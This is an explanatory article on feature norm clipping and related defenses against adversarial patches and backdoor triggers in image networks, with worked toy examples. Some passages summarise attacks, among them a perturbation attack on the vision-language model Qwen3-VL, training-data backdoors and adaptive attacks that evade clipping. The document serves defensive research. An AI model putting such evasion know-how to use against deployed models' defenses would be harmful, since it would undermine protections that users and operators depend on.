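# Limiting the norm of internal features as a defense against adversarial inputs

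## Adversarial inputs, internal features and the idea of squeezing

An adversarial input is an image, sound or text that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In an image, the alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be as obvious as a bright sticker. Some alterations make a neural network's internal features, the values it computes between input and answer, far larger than an ordinary image would. One kind of defense limits the size, or norm, of these features and shrinks any that exceed the limit. Feature norm clipping (FNC), a method from 2021, works this way. How much it helps depends on what the attacker changes in the image and whether the attacker knows about the limit.

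### Small changes everywhere, or a patch in one place

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by optimization, that makes a model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect. The attacker computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel value, and then shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error. An attack is called targeted if it aims for a particular wrong answer and untargeted if it aims for any wrong answer.

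*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why this works. Suppose a unit multiplies *n* inputs by weights of average magnitude *m* and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε*mn*. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With ε = 0.007 and *m* = 0.01, each shift adds only 0.00007 on average, but together they add about 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known classifier's answer on a photograph with an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

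Later attacks mostly take many small steps, after each of which they bring the image back within a permitted distance of the original. There are three common ways to measure that distance. For a change of (3, −4, 0) to three pixel values, the L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. The L0 norm is the number of changed values, 2. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 4/255 may therefore alter every value in the image, each by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. A norm ball is the set of vectors whose norm is at most a given radius, and projection means replacing a vector with the nearest point in such a set.

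Changes of that size still mislead current models. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes an attack on Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about images. Each perturbation was optimized until the model's internal representation of one picture resembled that of a different picture, position by position. At 4/255, the model named the false object, confirmed its presence and denied the real one in 38.2% of image pairs. At 2/255, it did all three in only 8.7% of pairs, but it confirmed the false object in 35.0%. The attack needs the model's weights, and the perturbation does not have to survive compression or rescaling, so these figures reflect a weakness of the model more than the likely success of a real-world attack.

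In the second threat, the change to the image no longer has to be faint. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced one small area of the image with a pattern whose pixel values had no limit. They optimized the pattern over many images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. Such a pattern is called a universal adversarial patch. When a printed sticker of one was placed on a table beside a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Attacks on software that locates people in pictures soon followed. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes how these attacks progressed from a single patch on each person to printed T-shirts, and then to fabric that repeats the pattern over the whole garment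 so that it works from every side.

A whole-image perturbation can change every pixel, but only slightly, while a patch can change pixels by any amount within a limited area. A defense's success against one is therefore poor evidence that it will work against the other. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that a defense often resists particular types of attack and that no single mechanism covers them all.

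### Feature maps, feature vectors and their norms

Most of this research in its first decade used convolutional networks, image models that pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a feature map, which is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one learned feature's value at every position, such as how strongly a furry texture appears there. The values of all channels at one position form a feature vector.

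Many networks apply global average pooling to the last feature map. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this method to replace a more complex final stage. The network averages the feature vectors over all positions, and a classifier turns that average into scores for "dog", "toaster" and other classes. Averaging discards position, which is useful because a dog should get the same label wherever it appears in the image, but this also helps an adversarial patch work wherever it is placed.

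A toy network with four positions and two channels, the first for dogs and the second for toasters, shows how this works. In the table, a patch covers the bottom left position.

| Position | Clean image | Image with patch | Image with patch, norms limited to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Top right | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Bottom left | (5, 0) | (0, 16) | (0, 5) |
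| Bottom right | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (4, 0.75) | (2.75, 4.75) | (2.75, 2) |

On the clean image, the dog channel has the higher average. The patch changes only one of the four positions, but the toaster channel now has the higher average because the vector at that position has length 16 and outweighs the other three, which have lengths 3, 4 and 5. Shrinking that vector to length 5 without changing its direction puts the dog channel ahead again, though by much less than on the clean image.

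"Feature norm" can mean the length of one feature vector, such as the 16 at the bottom left, or the length of one channel's whole grid. For example, the toaster channel of the patched image holds 0, 0, 16 and 3, so its length is √265, or about 16.3. The difference matters when comparing methods. FNC limits the length of feature vectors.

Real networks show the same pattern as the toy example. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, which introduced FNC, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed that the feature vector at the position of a patch usually has a much larger norm than the vectors elsewhere. *PatchGuard* (2020) rests on the similar reasoning that a patch that can reach only a few local features has to produce abnormally high values there to change the result. Both arguments depend on the attack being confined to one area. Yu and colleagues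 state that the effect appears only with localized perturbations, so there is no reason to expect a single very large vector when an attacker spreads small changes over the whole picture.

### Feature squeezing

The idea of limiting an attacker's options predates FNC and was first applied to pixels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued in *Feature Squeezing* that the space of possible inputs is often far larger than the task requires, and that attackers find their perturbations in the excess. They proposed reducing this space by mapping many possible inputs to one.

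Rounding is the clearest example of squeezing. A grayscale pixel can take 256 values, but people read handwritten digits just as well in pure black and white. If the defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, 128 shades collapse into each value. An attacker who darkens a pixel from 0.9 to 0.6 then has no effect, because both round to 1. Xu and colleagues also tried smoothing, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. Rounding works well against small changes to many pixels but does little against drastic changes to a few, which a median filter removes well.

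A defender can use a squeezer to clean an image or to detect an attack. To clean an image, the defender classifies the squeezed version instead of the original, hoping to get the right label. To detect an attack, the defender runs the model on both versions and compares the class probabilities. Xu and colleagues added up the absolute differences, which gives a score between 0 (identical predictions) and 2 (full confidence in two different classes). If the probabilities for two classes go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), the score is 1.4. An ordinary image should score close to 0 because squeezing hardly affects it, so a high score suggests an attack. Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold so that no more than about 5% of legitimate training images would exceed it. When they used several squeezers, they took the highest score.

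*Feature Squeezing* proposes detection as the defense. It does not recommend using a single squeezer to clean inputs, for a reason that applies to the whole family of methods. Squeezing erases differences within each group of merged inputs but magnifies them at the border between groups, and an attacker who knows where the border lies can exploit this. For example, an attacker can send an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a uniform gray, but rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 produces whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

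### A norm limit as squeezing inside the network

A limit on feature norms also fits this description. With a radius of 5, the vectors (6, 8), (9, 12) and (30, 40) all become (3, 4). The limit moves every vector beyond the radius to the point where its ray from the origin crosses the surface of the norm ball. An attacker who can produce a vector of length 50 therefore gains nothing over one who can produce a vector of length 5 in the same direction.

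Treating FNC as squeezing is an interpretation. Yu and colleagues describe it as clipping, restricting and suppressing, and they developed it after observing large norms under patches. In squeezing terms, FNC is a cleaning step, because the clipped network's answer is used without comparing it to the unclipped network's. The picture of the ray is exact only for a given radius, and in FNC the radius depends on the mean norm of the feature map.

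The analogy is useful mainly for showing how a norm limit differs from rounding. Rounding merges inputs that lie close together, so it can absorb a small perturbation anywhere in the image. A norm limit merges only vectors that are too long and leaves those inside the ball unchanged, including any small perturbations to them. It also preserves direction. In the table, the clipped patch vector still points entirely toward "toaster" and loses only its excess weight in the average. An attack that turns many feature vectors slightly, without lengthening any of them much, would therefore pass through unchanged. The attack on Qwen3-VL shows that an objective can depend on direction alone, since it maximizes cosine similarity, which ignores length.

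Internal features also lack the natural scale that pixels have. Goodfellow and colleagues found this to be a problem when they trained networks with perturbations of fixed size added to the hidden layers. When the activations were unbounded, they became so large during training that the perturbations were trivial by comparison. Similarly, a norm limit of 5 is severe in a network whose typical feature vector has length 50, but it has little or no effect if the typical length is 1.

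### What the attacker knows

Published success rates for defenses are hard to compare without knowing what information the attacker had in each experiment. A white-box attacker uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks these and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of robustness.

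An attacker can have white-box access to a model without knowing about its defense. In a non-adaptive attack, for example, someone can optimize a patch using all the weights of an undefended network, then try it on a defended copy. Xu and colleagues ran their main tests this way, with an attacker who had the full model but was unaware of the squeezers. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) criticizes papers that claim security only against such "oblivious" attackers. The category came from earlier work by Carlini, which used it as an example of an extremely weak attacker.

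In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs or optimizes the attack against the defended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires that the attacker build the attack after the defender has completely specified the defense.

A defense needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how it works, because defenses do not stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) cites Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security that a system should remain secure even when the opponent knows how it works. A failed attack also proves little about the attacks nobody tried. If a defense only makes the gradients useless to an existing attack, the harmful perturbations still exist, and a different search can find them. The paper calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary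 but not sufficient.

A defense that has passed an adaptive test may still be breakable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. Their attacks were tailored to each defense but usually simpler than those in the original papers. The most basic adaptive attack on a norm limit is to optimize the patch through the limited network, and Yu and colleagues tested FNC against this. A more determined attacker could enlarge the patch, or look for a pattern that spreads its effect over many positions at moderate norms.

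### Measures of success

For classifiers the two basic figures are clean accuracy, on inputs that nobody has attacked, and adversarial accuracy, on attacked inputs. Attack strength is how much an attack lowers performance at a given perturbation size or patch size. Suppose that a patch covering 5% of the image takes an undefended network from 76% to 6%, and a defended one from 72% to 52%. The defense has cut the attack's strength from 70 points to 20, at a price of 4 points of clean accuracy, and has shown nothing yet about a patch of 10%. (Xu and colleagues use "strength" for ε, the permitted size of the change, which is a different quantity.)

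Object detectors draw boxes around objects. A predicted box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision (AP) uses this rule to score detectors from 0 to 100 percent, with higher scores for finding the objects without raising false alarms.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, measured digital attacks on person detectors by average precision (AP). They scaled each patch to the person wearing it. The edge of the baseline patch is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box, and a patch with a relative size of 1.5 has an edge 1.5 times as long and 2.25 times the area. For photographs of real clothing, they used the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped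 the wearer by more than 0.5.

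## Ways to limit the norm of features

To limit feature norms, a designer must choose a norm, the group of values it measures, and the limit itself. Two defenses that both "clip large activations" can differ so much in these choices that a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Projecting one vector onto a norm ball

Projection moves a vector outside the ball to the nearest point in the ball, measured by straight-line distance even when another norm defines the ball. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) uses this definition for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. The vector (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5, an L∞ norm of 4 and an L1 norm of 7, so it lies outside a ball of radius 2 under all three norms.

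Projecting a vector onto the L2 ball multiplies it by the radius and divides it by its length, if it is longer than the radius. With a radius of 2, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6). Projecting onto the L∞ ball caps the magnitude of each value separately, which gives (2, 2). Attackers use the same two operations to keep a perturbation within its permitted size, for example in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025).

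Projecting onto the L1 ball takes more work. The projection subtracts the same amount from every absolute value, sets any negative results to zero, and keeps the original signs. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls this soft-thresholding and finds the amount by sorting the values from largest to smallest. *PARNES* (2009) calculates it by adding up the *k* largest absolute values, subtracting the radius and dividing by *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the result does not exceed the *k*th largest absolute value. For (3, 4) and a radius of 2, *k* = 1 gives (4 − 2)/1 = 2, and *k* = 2 gives (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5. Since 2.5 is below the second-largest value, 3, the projection subtracts 2.5 from each value, giving (0.5, 1.5).

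| Norm | Operation on (3, 4) with radius 2 | Result | Second value divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Multiply by 2/5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.33, as before |
| L∞ | Cap each value at 2 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| L1 | Subtract 2.5 from each value | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 |

Only the L2 projection preserves the vector's direction, and therefore the ratios between features. The L∞ projection evens out the channels. The L1 projection increases the relative differences between channels and can erase the weaker ones. For example, with a radius of 2, it changes (1, 4) to (0, 2). It is therefore an odd choice against a patch whose feature vector is concentrated in a few channels, because it would keep only the part the attacker cares about. All three projections give the same result when a vector has a single nonzero value. With a radius of 5, each changes the toy network's patch vector from (0, 16) to (0, 5).

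How much a given radius allows also depends on the norm. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* notes that an L∞ limit of 3/255 on a 224 by 224 color image allows an L2 norm of about 5, because many small changes add up. Similarly, if a feature vector has 2,048 channels and each may reach 1, its L2 norm may reach √2048, or about 45.

### Vectors, channels and single activations

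A limit can apply to any of several groups of values in a feature map. In the formulas below, *r* is a radius, *z* is a cap, and the double bars stand for the L2 norm.

| What the limit applies to | Values that the norm covers | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector *v* at one position | All channels at that position | *v* × min(1, *r*/‖*v*‖) |
| Grid *G* of one channel | All positions in that channel | *G* × min(1, *r*/‖*G*‖) |
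| Single activation *a* | That value alone | min(*a*, *z*) |

The last formula assumes that activations cannot be negative. This is true of networks that use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If every activation has the same cap, as in networks with a bounded ReLU, the operation is the L∞ projection.

On the patched image in the toy network, capping each activation at 5 has the same effect as limiting the length of each feature vector to 5, because the patch vector has only one nonzero value. In general the two differ a great deal. For example, the cap would not change a vector with 100 channels at 4 each, although its length is 40.

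A limit of 5 can instead apply to the length of each channel's grid. The toaster channel has a length of about 16.3, so the limit multiplies its four values by 0.31. The dog channel holds 3, 4, 0 and 4, with a length of about 6.4, so its values are multiplied by 0.78. The averages become 2.15 for dog and 1.46 for toaster, so dog again has the higher average. But within the toaster channel, the ratio of the patch's value to that of the genuine toaster-like feature at the bottom right is still 16 to 3, because both shrank by the same factor. The feature vector at the bottom right has also changed direction, from (4, 3) to about (3.12, 0.92), although the patch did not cover that position.

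However, when a patch and a large object activate different channels, limiting the norm of each channel's whole grid favors the object. Suppose each channel has 49 positions. An object that fills the image might give its channel a value of 1 everywhere, for an average of 1 and an L2 norm of 7. A patch that reaches only one position needs a value of 49 there to produce the same average, which gives its channel a norm of 49. A limit of 7 leaves the object's channel unchanged and reduces the average of the patch's channel from 1 to 1/7.

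The evidence for projecting each channel's grid onto a norm ball is indirect, because no published study appears to have measured how much this weakens attacks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* that attacks shift the means and standard deviations of channels. Such shifts can change a grid's norm, because its squared length equals the number of positions times the sum of the squared mean and the squared standard deviation. However, their defense replaces these statistics with random draws, which can increase the norm as well as reduce it.

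*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) uses another related method, channel-wise normalization, to defend against hidden triggers that also falsify a model's explanations of its answers. It normalizes the channels after every convolutional layer, using averages over a batch of images as well as over positions. Normalization raises weak channels as well as lowering strong ones, so neither method isolates the effect of an upper limit.

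### A fixed limit, and why it must come before pooling

The simplest way to choose a radius is to run clean images through the network, record the norms at each layer and set the limit near the top of that range. An attacker cannot change this limit because it is fixed in advance. However, it must be high enough to accommodate unusual clean images, and an attacker can use features up to that norm in every image. If clean vectors have an average length of 1 but occasionally reach 4, a radius of 4 will leave nearly all of them unchanged but allow a patch to produce vectors four times the average length.

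*Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution* (2017) tried a stricter constraint. It rescales the feature vector that enters the final classifier to a fixed length, lengthening short vectors as well as shrinking long ones. Networks trained this way resisted attacks better than networks trained with the ordinary loss.

The benefit must come mostly from training, because rescaling the final vector in a finished network would hardly change the ranking of the classes. Rescaling multiplies the vector's contribution to every class score by the same number, so only the constant terms that classifiers add to each score could alter the ranking. For the same reason, a defense like FNC has to act before global average pooling. Once the toy network has averaged the patched image to (2.75, 4.75), the toaster channel stays larger whatever the vector's length. Before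 the averaging, a limit can still shrink the features at one position without changing the others.

### Caps learned for each channel

A defender can also set the caps by optimization. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC), to defend against backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds altered images to the training data, each with a trigger such as a small pattern and usually with a false label. The trained model then classifies images normally unless they contain the trigger, in which case it outputs the class the attacker chose.

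MMAC replaces each activation with the smaller of its value and a cap. In convolutional layers, each channel has its own cap, which applies at every position (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023, *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*). The cap limits single activations but not the norm of the channel's grid, because every position may hold a value just below the cap.

The defender needs the trained network and a small set of clean images, 50 per class in the main experiments. The optimizer adjusts only the caps, not the network's weights, to keep the capped network's class scores on clean images close to the original scores and to reduce the largest margin by which any possible image could make one class beat the rest. To estimate that margin, the method starts from random images and changes them by gradient ascent to favor each class in turn. It then adjusts the caps, searches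 for new images and repeats. It also raises or lowers the relative weight of the two aims to keep accuracy on the clean set above a threshold such as 95%.

Wang and colleagues tested MMAC on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. When the trigger was a 3 by 3 pixel patch, the caps reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 2.21%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.63% to 88.42%. The caps were much less effective against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, where the success rate averaged 26.19% and varied widely between models. They found that this trigger raises activations only slightly above those of clean images, so a cap removes little.

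These results do not directly apply to adversarial patches. A backdoor works because the network learned the trigger during training, and *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* attributes the large activations to overfitting on the poisoned data. An adversarial patch attacks an unpoisoned network, and the attacker can keep optimizing the patch after the defender has set the caps. A backdoor attacker normally has to choose the trigger before the defender repairs the network.

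Wang and colleagues did test an attacker who controlled the whole training process, knew how the caps would be chosen, and trained the network to recognize the trigger without exceeding them. As the attacker put more weight on staying below the caps, the success rate against MMAC rose from 2.48% to 53.08%, but the undefended model's clean accuracy dropped from 90.03% to 77.77%. That drop makes a victim less likely to accept the model. An attacker who prints a patch doesn't have this problem, because the patch doesn't change the model's accuracy on other images.

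An extension of MMAC uses the caps to detect adversarial inputs, much as Xu and colleagues used rounded pixels. It compares the original network with the capped one and raises an alarm if their answers differ or if the winning margin shrinks unusually far. It can then reject the image or take the capped network's highest-scoring class other than the one the original network chose. This reduced the success rate of the chessboard trigger to 0.45%. Even a cap too loose to correct an answer can therefore change the output enough to expose the trigger.

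### Feature norm clipping

FNC has neither a fixed radius nor learned caps. For each image and each layer it computes the mean length *m* of the feature vectors, then limits every vector to a multiple α of that mean:

new vector = (*f*/‖*f*‖) × min(‖*f*‖, α*m*)

Here *f* is the feature vector at one position. The fraction keeps its direction, and the minimum sets its new length. This is the L2 projection with a radius computed from the current feature map. If all the activations at a layer doubled, the radius would double too, so the same α works for layers whose typical norms are very different.

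Yu and colleagues suggest an α between 1.0 and 1.1 for networks with many FNC layers, although they used 1.2 on CIFAR-10. These values are low for a method described as protection against extreme norms. At α = 1, FNC shortens every vector longer than the average, so it acts on almost every image, with or without a patch. A higher α preserves more clean accuracy, but if it is too high, the patch keeps too much of its influence.

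In the toy network, the outcome can be sensitive to α. On the patched image the vectors have lengths 3, 4, 16 and 5, with a mean of 7. At α = 1, FNC reduces the patch vector to (0, 7), and the dog average is slightly higher than the toaster average, 2.75 to 2.5. At α = 1.2 the limit is 8.4, the toaster average rises to 2.85, and the attack succeeds. The mean length on the clean image is 4.25, so the patch raised its own limit, which could not have happened with a fixed radius.

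FNC layers go between the main building blocks of a network. In ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, they follow each residual block, a group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. Yu and colleagues place FNC layers throughout the network because the excess norm under a patch builds up with depth. FNC adds no trainable parameters and increases the arithmetic in ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, by about 5%. When the researchers tried fewer FNC layers, they always kept the one after the last block and spaced the others evenly. Clean accuracy rose as they removed layers, but adversarial accuracy fell when too few were left.

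Inserting these layers into a trained network disturbs its batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both estimated during training. Suppose the stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 1. If clipping earlier in the network lowers the channel's actual mean to 1.5, the normalized values will center on −0.5 instead of 0, and later layers will receive inputs in a range they were not trained on. Yu and colleagues therefore run the training images through the clipped network and update the stored statistics, which takes much less computation than retraining the network.

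### One outlier among 49 positions

The last feature map of a ResNet-50 has 49 positions (7 by 7) for a standard 224 by 224 image. If 48 feature vectors have length 1 and the vector under a patch has length 10, the lengths add up to 58 and the patch accounts for about 17% of the total. With α = 1, FNC shortens the patch vector to the mean length, 58/49 or about 1.18, and leaves the others unchanged. The patch's share falls to about 2.4% of the new total of 49.18, slightly more than the 2.0% each position would have if all the lengths were equal.

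The attacker can respond by making the vector still longer, since this also raises the mean.

| Length of patch vector | Share before FNC | Limit at α = 1 | Share after one FNC layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.2% | 1.18 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 67.6% | 3.02 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 95.4% | 21.39 | 30.8% |

A single FNC layer therefore sets no absolute limit on the patch's feature length, but each additional unit of length raises the clipping limit by only 1/49. A second FNC layer would remove most of the patch's remaining advantage. If it received the map from the bottom row unchanged, the mean would be about 1.42 and the patch's share would fall from 30.8% to 2.9%. In a real network, the layers in between alter the features, so the patch can regain some of its lead before the next FNC layer. Lengths of 100 or 1,000 are also far above what Yu and colleagues observed. In the last feature map of an undefended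 ResNet-50, the patch's largest change to a feature vector averaged about 3.4 times the mean length on the clean image.

A patch's share of the summed norms also doesn't determine its influence on the answer, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If the 48 clean vectors all support the same class, a patch with 2.4% of the summed norms has a negligible effect. But if 24 of them point one way and 24 the opposite way, they cancel completely, and the clipped patch vector determines the direction of the average.

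Clipping also changes the gradient an adaptive attacker would use. Lengthening the patch vector has almost no effect after clipping, but changing its direction still does. In the example, clipping scales a small perpendicular change to the original vector by 1.18/10, to about 12% of its size. The gradient is weaker but still useful, so the attacker can optimize a patch through the FNC layers without approximating them.

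### Suppressing large norms below the limit

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced feature norm suppressing (FNS), the successor to FNC, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing*. FNS has clipping, exponential and Gaussian variants, called FNS-C, FNS-E and FNS-G. jschenthu's GitHub repository *FNS* lists the settings for the classification datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the object detection dataset VOC07.

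| Dataset | Clipping limit, FNS-C | Clipping limit, FNS-E | Clipping limit, FNS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| ImageNet | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| VOC07 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The clipping limits for FNS-C on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match values of α that Yu and colleagues used for FNC, so FNS-C is probably FNC under a new name. The undefended models run with a limit of 1,000, which no vector is likely to reach.

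A second setting, "dr", is 1 for FNS-C, 1.5 for FNS-E and 2 for FNS-G. FNS-C and FNS-E share an attack script, which suggests that clipping is a special case of the exponential variant where the norm stays constant beyond the limit. With a higher setting, the norm presumably falls as the original vector gets longer. To illustrate with made-up curves, suppose the limit is 2. Clipping turns lengths of 2, 4 and 6 into 2, 2 and 2. An exponential curve might turn them into 2, 1 and 0.5, and a Gaussian curve, which falls slowly at first and then steeply, might turn them into 2, 1 and 0.125.

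If the variants do work like this, an attacker who exceeds the limit loses influence and should stay close to it. But genuine features can exceed the limit too. Clipping leaves a small, vivid object with as much weight as any other position, whereas a curve that falls beyond the limit could give it less weight than the background. This may be why the settings for FNS-E and FNS-G allow slightly longer vectors before suppression begins.

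Another way to avoid clipping genuine features is to locate the patch first. Adversarial Patch-feature Energy (APE), a 2022 method that Zhang and colleagues describe in their review of defenses, uses outlier features from several layers to find suspicious regions. It then clips outliers in the first layer only inside those regions. The rest of the image passes through unaltered, including any part of a patch that the search misses.

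## What the mathematics shows about norm limits

A norm limit can weaken an attack only if the attack makes some internal vectors unusually long. Yu and colleagues worked out why an adversarial patch should produce such vectors, starting from how far one part of an image can influence a feature map.

### Why a successful patch produces long vectors

The receptive field of a feature vector is the part of the image that can affect it. Pixels at the center of this field matter more than pixels at its edge because they reach the feature by more routes. In a one-dimensional network with four layers, where each unit adds two neighboring values from the layer below, five pixels feed the top unit, and the numbers of routes from them are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved this for simplified networks in *Understanding the Effective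 Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They call the region with non-negligible influence the "effective receptive field". Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number.

A patch should therefore change the nearest feature vectors most, and its effect should fade with distance along a similar curve. Yu and colleagues combine this with global average pooling. At each position, let *c* be the clean feature vector and *d* the change the patch causes. The score of a class is the average of (*c* + *d*)·*w* over all positions, plus a constant, where *w* is the weight vector of that class. The attack succeeds if the target class scores higher than the original class.

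To turn this into a condition on lengths, they assume that the clean features point exactly along the original class's weight vector and add nothing to the target's score. They also assume that the two weight vectors are perpendicular, that the target's is no longer than the original's, and that the constants are negligible. The most efficient change then points toward the target class and away from the original class in equal measure, which makes each unit of its length worth √2 units of clean feature. The attack can only succeed if

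√2 × (mean length of *d*) > (mean length of *c*)

The patch must therefore change the vectors by an average of at least 71% of the mean clean length over the whole map. An attack that acted evenly on all positions could keep every change at that average, but a patch acts mostly on nearby positions, so its largest change must be well above it. Yu and colleagues estimate from the effective receptive field of ResNet-50, which has a measured radius of 71 pixels, that the largest change must exceed 2.2 times the mean clean length. This implies that it is about 3.1 times the mean change.

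### How well the estimate fits

Yu and colleagues checked the estimate on ImageNet photographs with randomly placed patches that covered 5% of the image. They made the patches with LaVAN, an attack that maximizes the gap between the scores of the target class and the original class. The ratio of the largest change to the mean clean length exceeded 2.2 on 99.2% of the tested images. The average ratio rose with depth, from 1.05 at the end of the first of ResNet-50's four stages to 1.80 and 2.98 after the next two and 3.39 in the last feature map. These averages use the mean change at the center of the patch instead of the largest change, because the early feature maps are not smooth.

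The value 2.2 is an estimate that an attack can undercut, although Yu and colleagues call it a lower bound. It assumes that the clean features align perfectly with their own class, which makes that class as hard to beat as possible. In a real network the alignment is weaker, so a smaller change can be enough. The estimate also assumes that the attacker finds the ideal direction, which a real patch does not, and this error makes the estimate too low rather than too high. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training reaches neither limit and rely on the two errors roughly canceling, which the measurements support for this network and attack. But LaVAN is not optimized to keep feature norms low, so the histogram only shows what ordinary patches do. A patch optimized to succeed with short vectors would test the estimate more severely.

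The ratio also measures how much a vector changes, not how long the attacked vector is. Suppose the clean vector under the patch has the mean length, 1. A change of length 3.39 leaves a vector of length at least 2.39, but a change of length 1.05 could leave one as short as 0.05. The measurements therefore show that a clipping layer would have unusually long vectors to shorten late in the network, but they don't show this for the first stage.

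For the intermediate layers, Yu and colleagues infer a convolution's input from its output. If the output is large at the patch and small elsewhere, the input should also be large near the patch, because the inverse of a convolution spreads each value with weights that decay exponentially with distance. The argument covers only one channel in one dimension and omits the nonlinear steps between layers, so the measured ratios are better evidence for these layers than the derivation.

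The theory of effective receptive fields also assumes idealized networks. Luo and colleagues assume that every layer has the same weights or, for random weights, the same variance up to a constant factor. For ReLU, they also assume that whether a unit is active does not depend on the weights or on the gradients from the layers above. In their experiments with untrained networks, the width of the effective receptive field grew with the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. But they found that effective receptive fields grow during training, which spreads a patch's influence more widely.

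"Concentrated" is therefore a relative term. A circle with a radius of 71 pixels covers about 32% of a 224 by 224 image, or the equivalent of 15 or 16 of the 49 positions in the last feature map, although the influence fades toward its edge. *PatchGuard* reports a more direct measurement, made by passing each feature vector of a ResNet-50 through the final classifier separately to see which class each position favored. On clean ImageNet images, 59.9% of positions favored a wrong class, compared with 84.4% when a patch covered 3% of the pixels. The increase of 24.5 percentage points corresponds to about 12 of 49 positions. The experiments also confirmed that patches produce extremely large scores for the wrong class at some positions. An upper limit on length addresses these extreme values but does little to reduce the number of positions that favor a wrong class because of the patch.

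### What a fixed ball guarantees

Suppose the radius is fixed in advance. Projection onto the ball then never increases the L2 distance between two vectors. To prove this, let *x* and *y* be any two vectors and let *p* and *q* be their projections. The line from *p* to *x* and the line from *p* to *q* cannot form an angle of less than 90 degrees. If they did, a small step from *p* toward *q* would lead closer to *x*. That step would stay inside the ball, because the ball is convex, so *p* would not be the nearest point to *x*. In symbols, (*x* − *p*)·(*q* − *p*) ≤ 0. The same reasoning at *q* gives (*y* − *q*)·(*p* − *q*) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

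‖*p* − *q*‖² ≤ (*x* − *y*)·(*p* − *q*) ≤ ‖*x* − *y*‖ × ‖*p* − *q*‖

The second step holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If *p* and *q* differ, dividing by ‖*p* − *q*‖ shows that *p* and *q* are no farther apart than *x* and *y*. With a radius of 5, for example, (6, 8) and (8, 6) become (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the distance between them falls from 2.83 to 1.41. If the network projects every position separately, the distance between two whole feature maps cannot grow either, because its square is the sum of the squared distances at each position.

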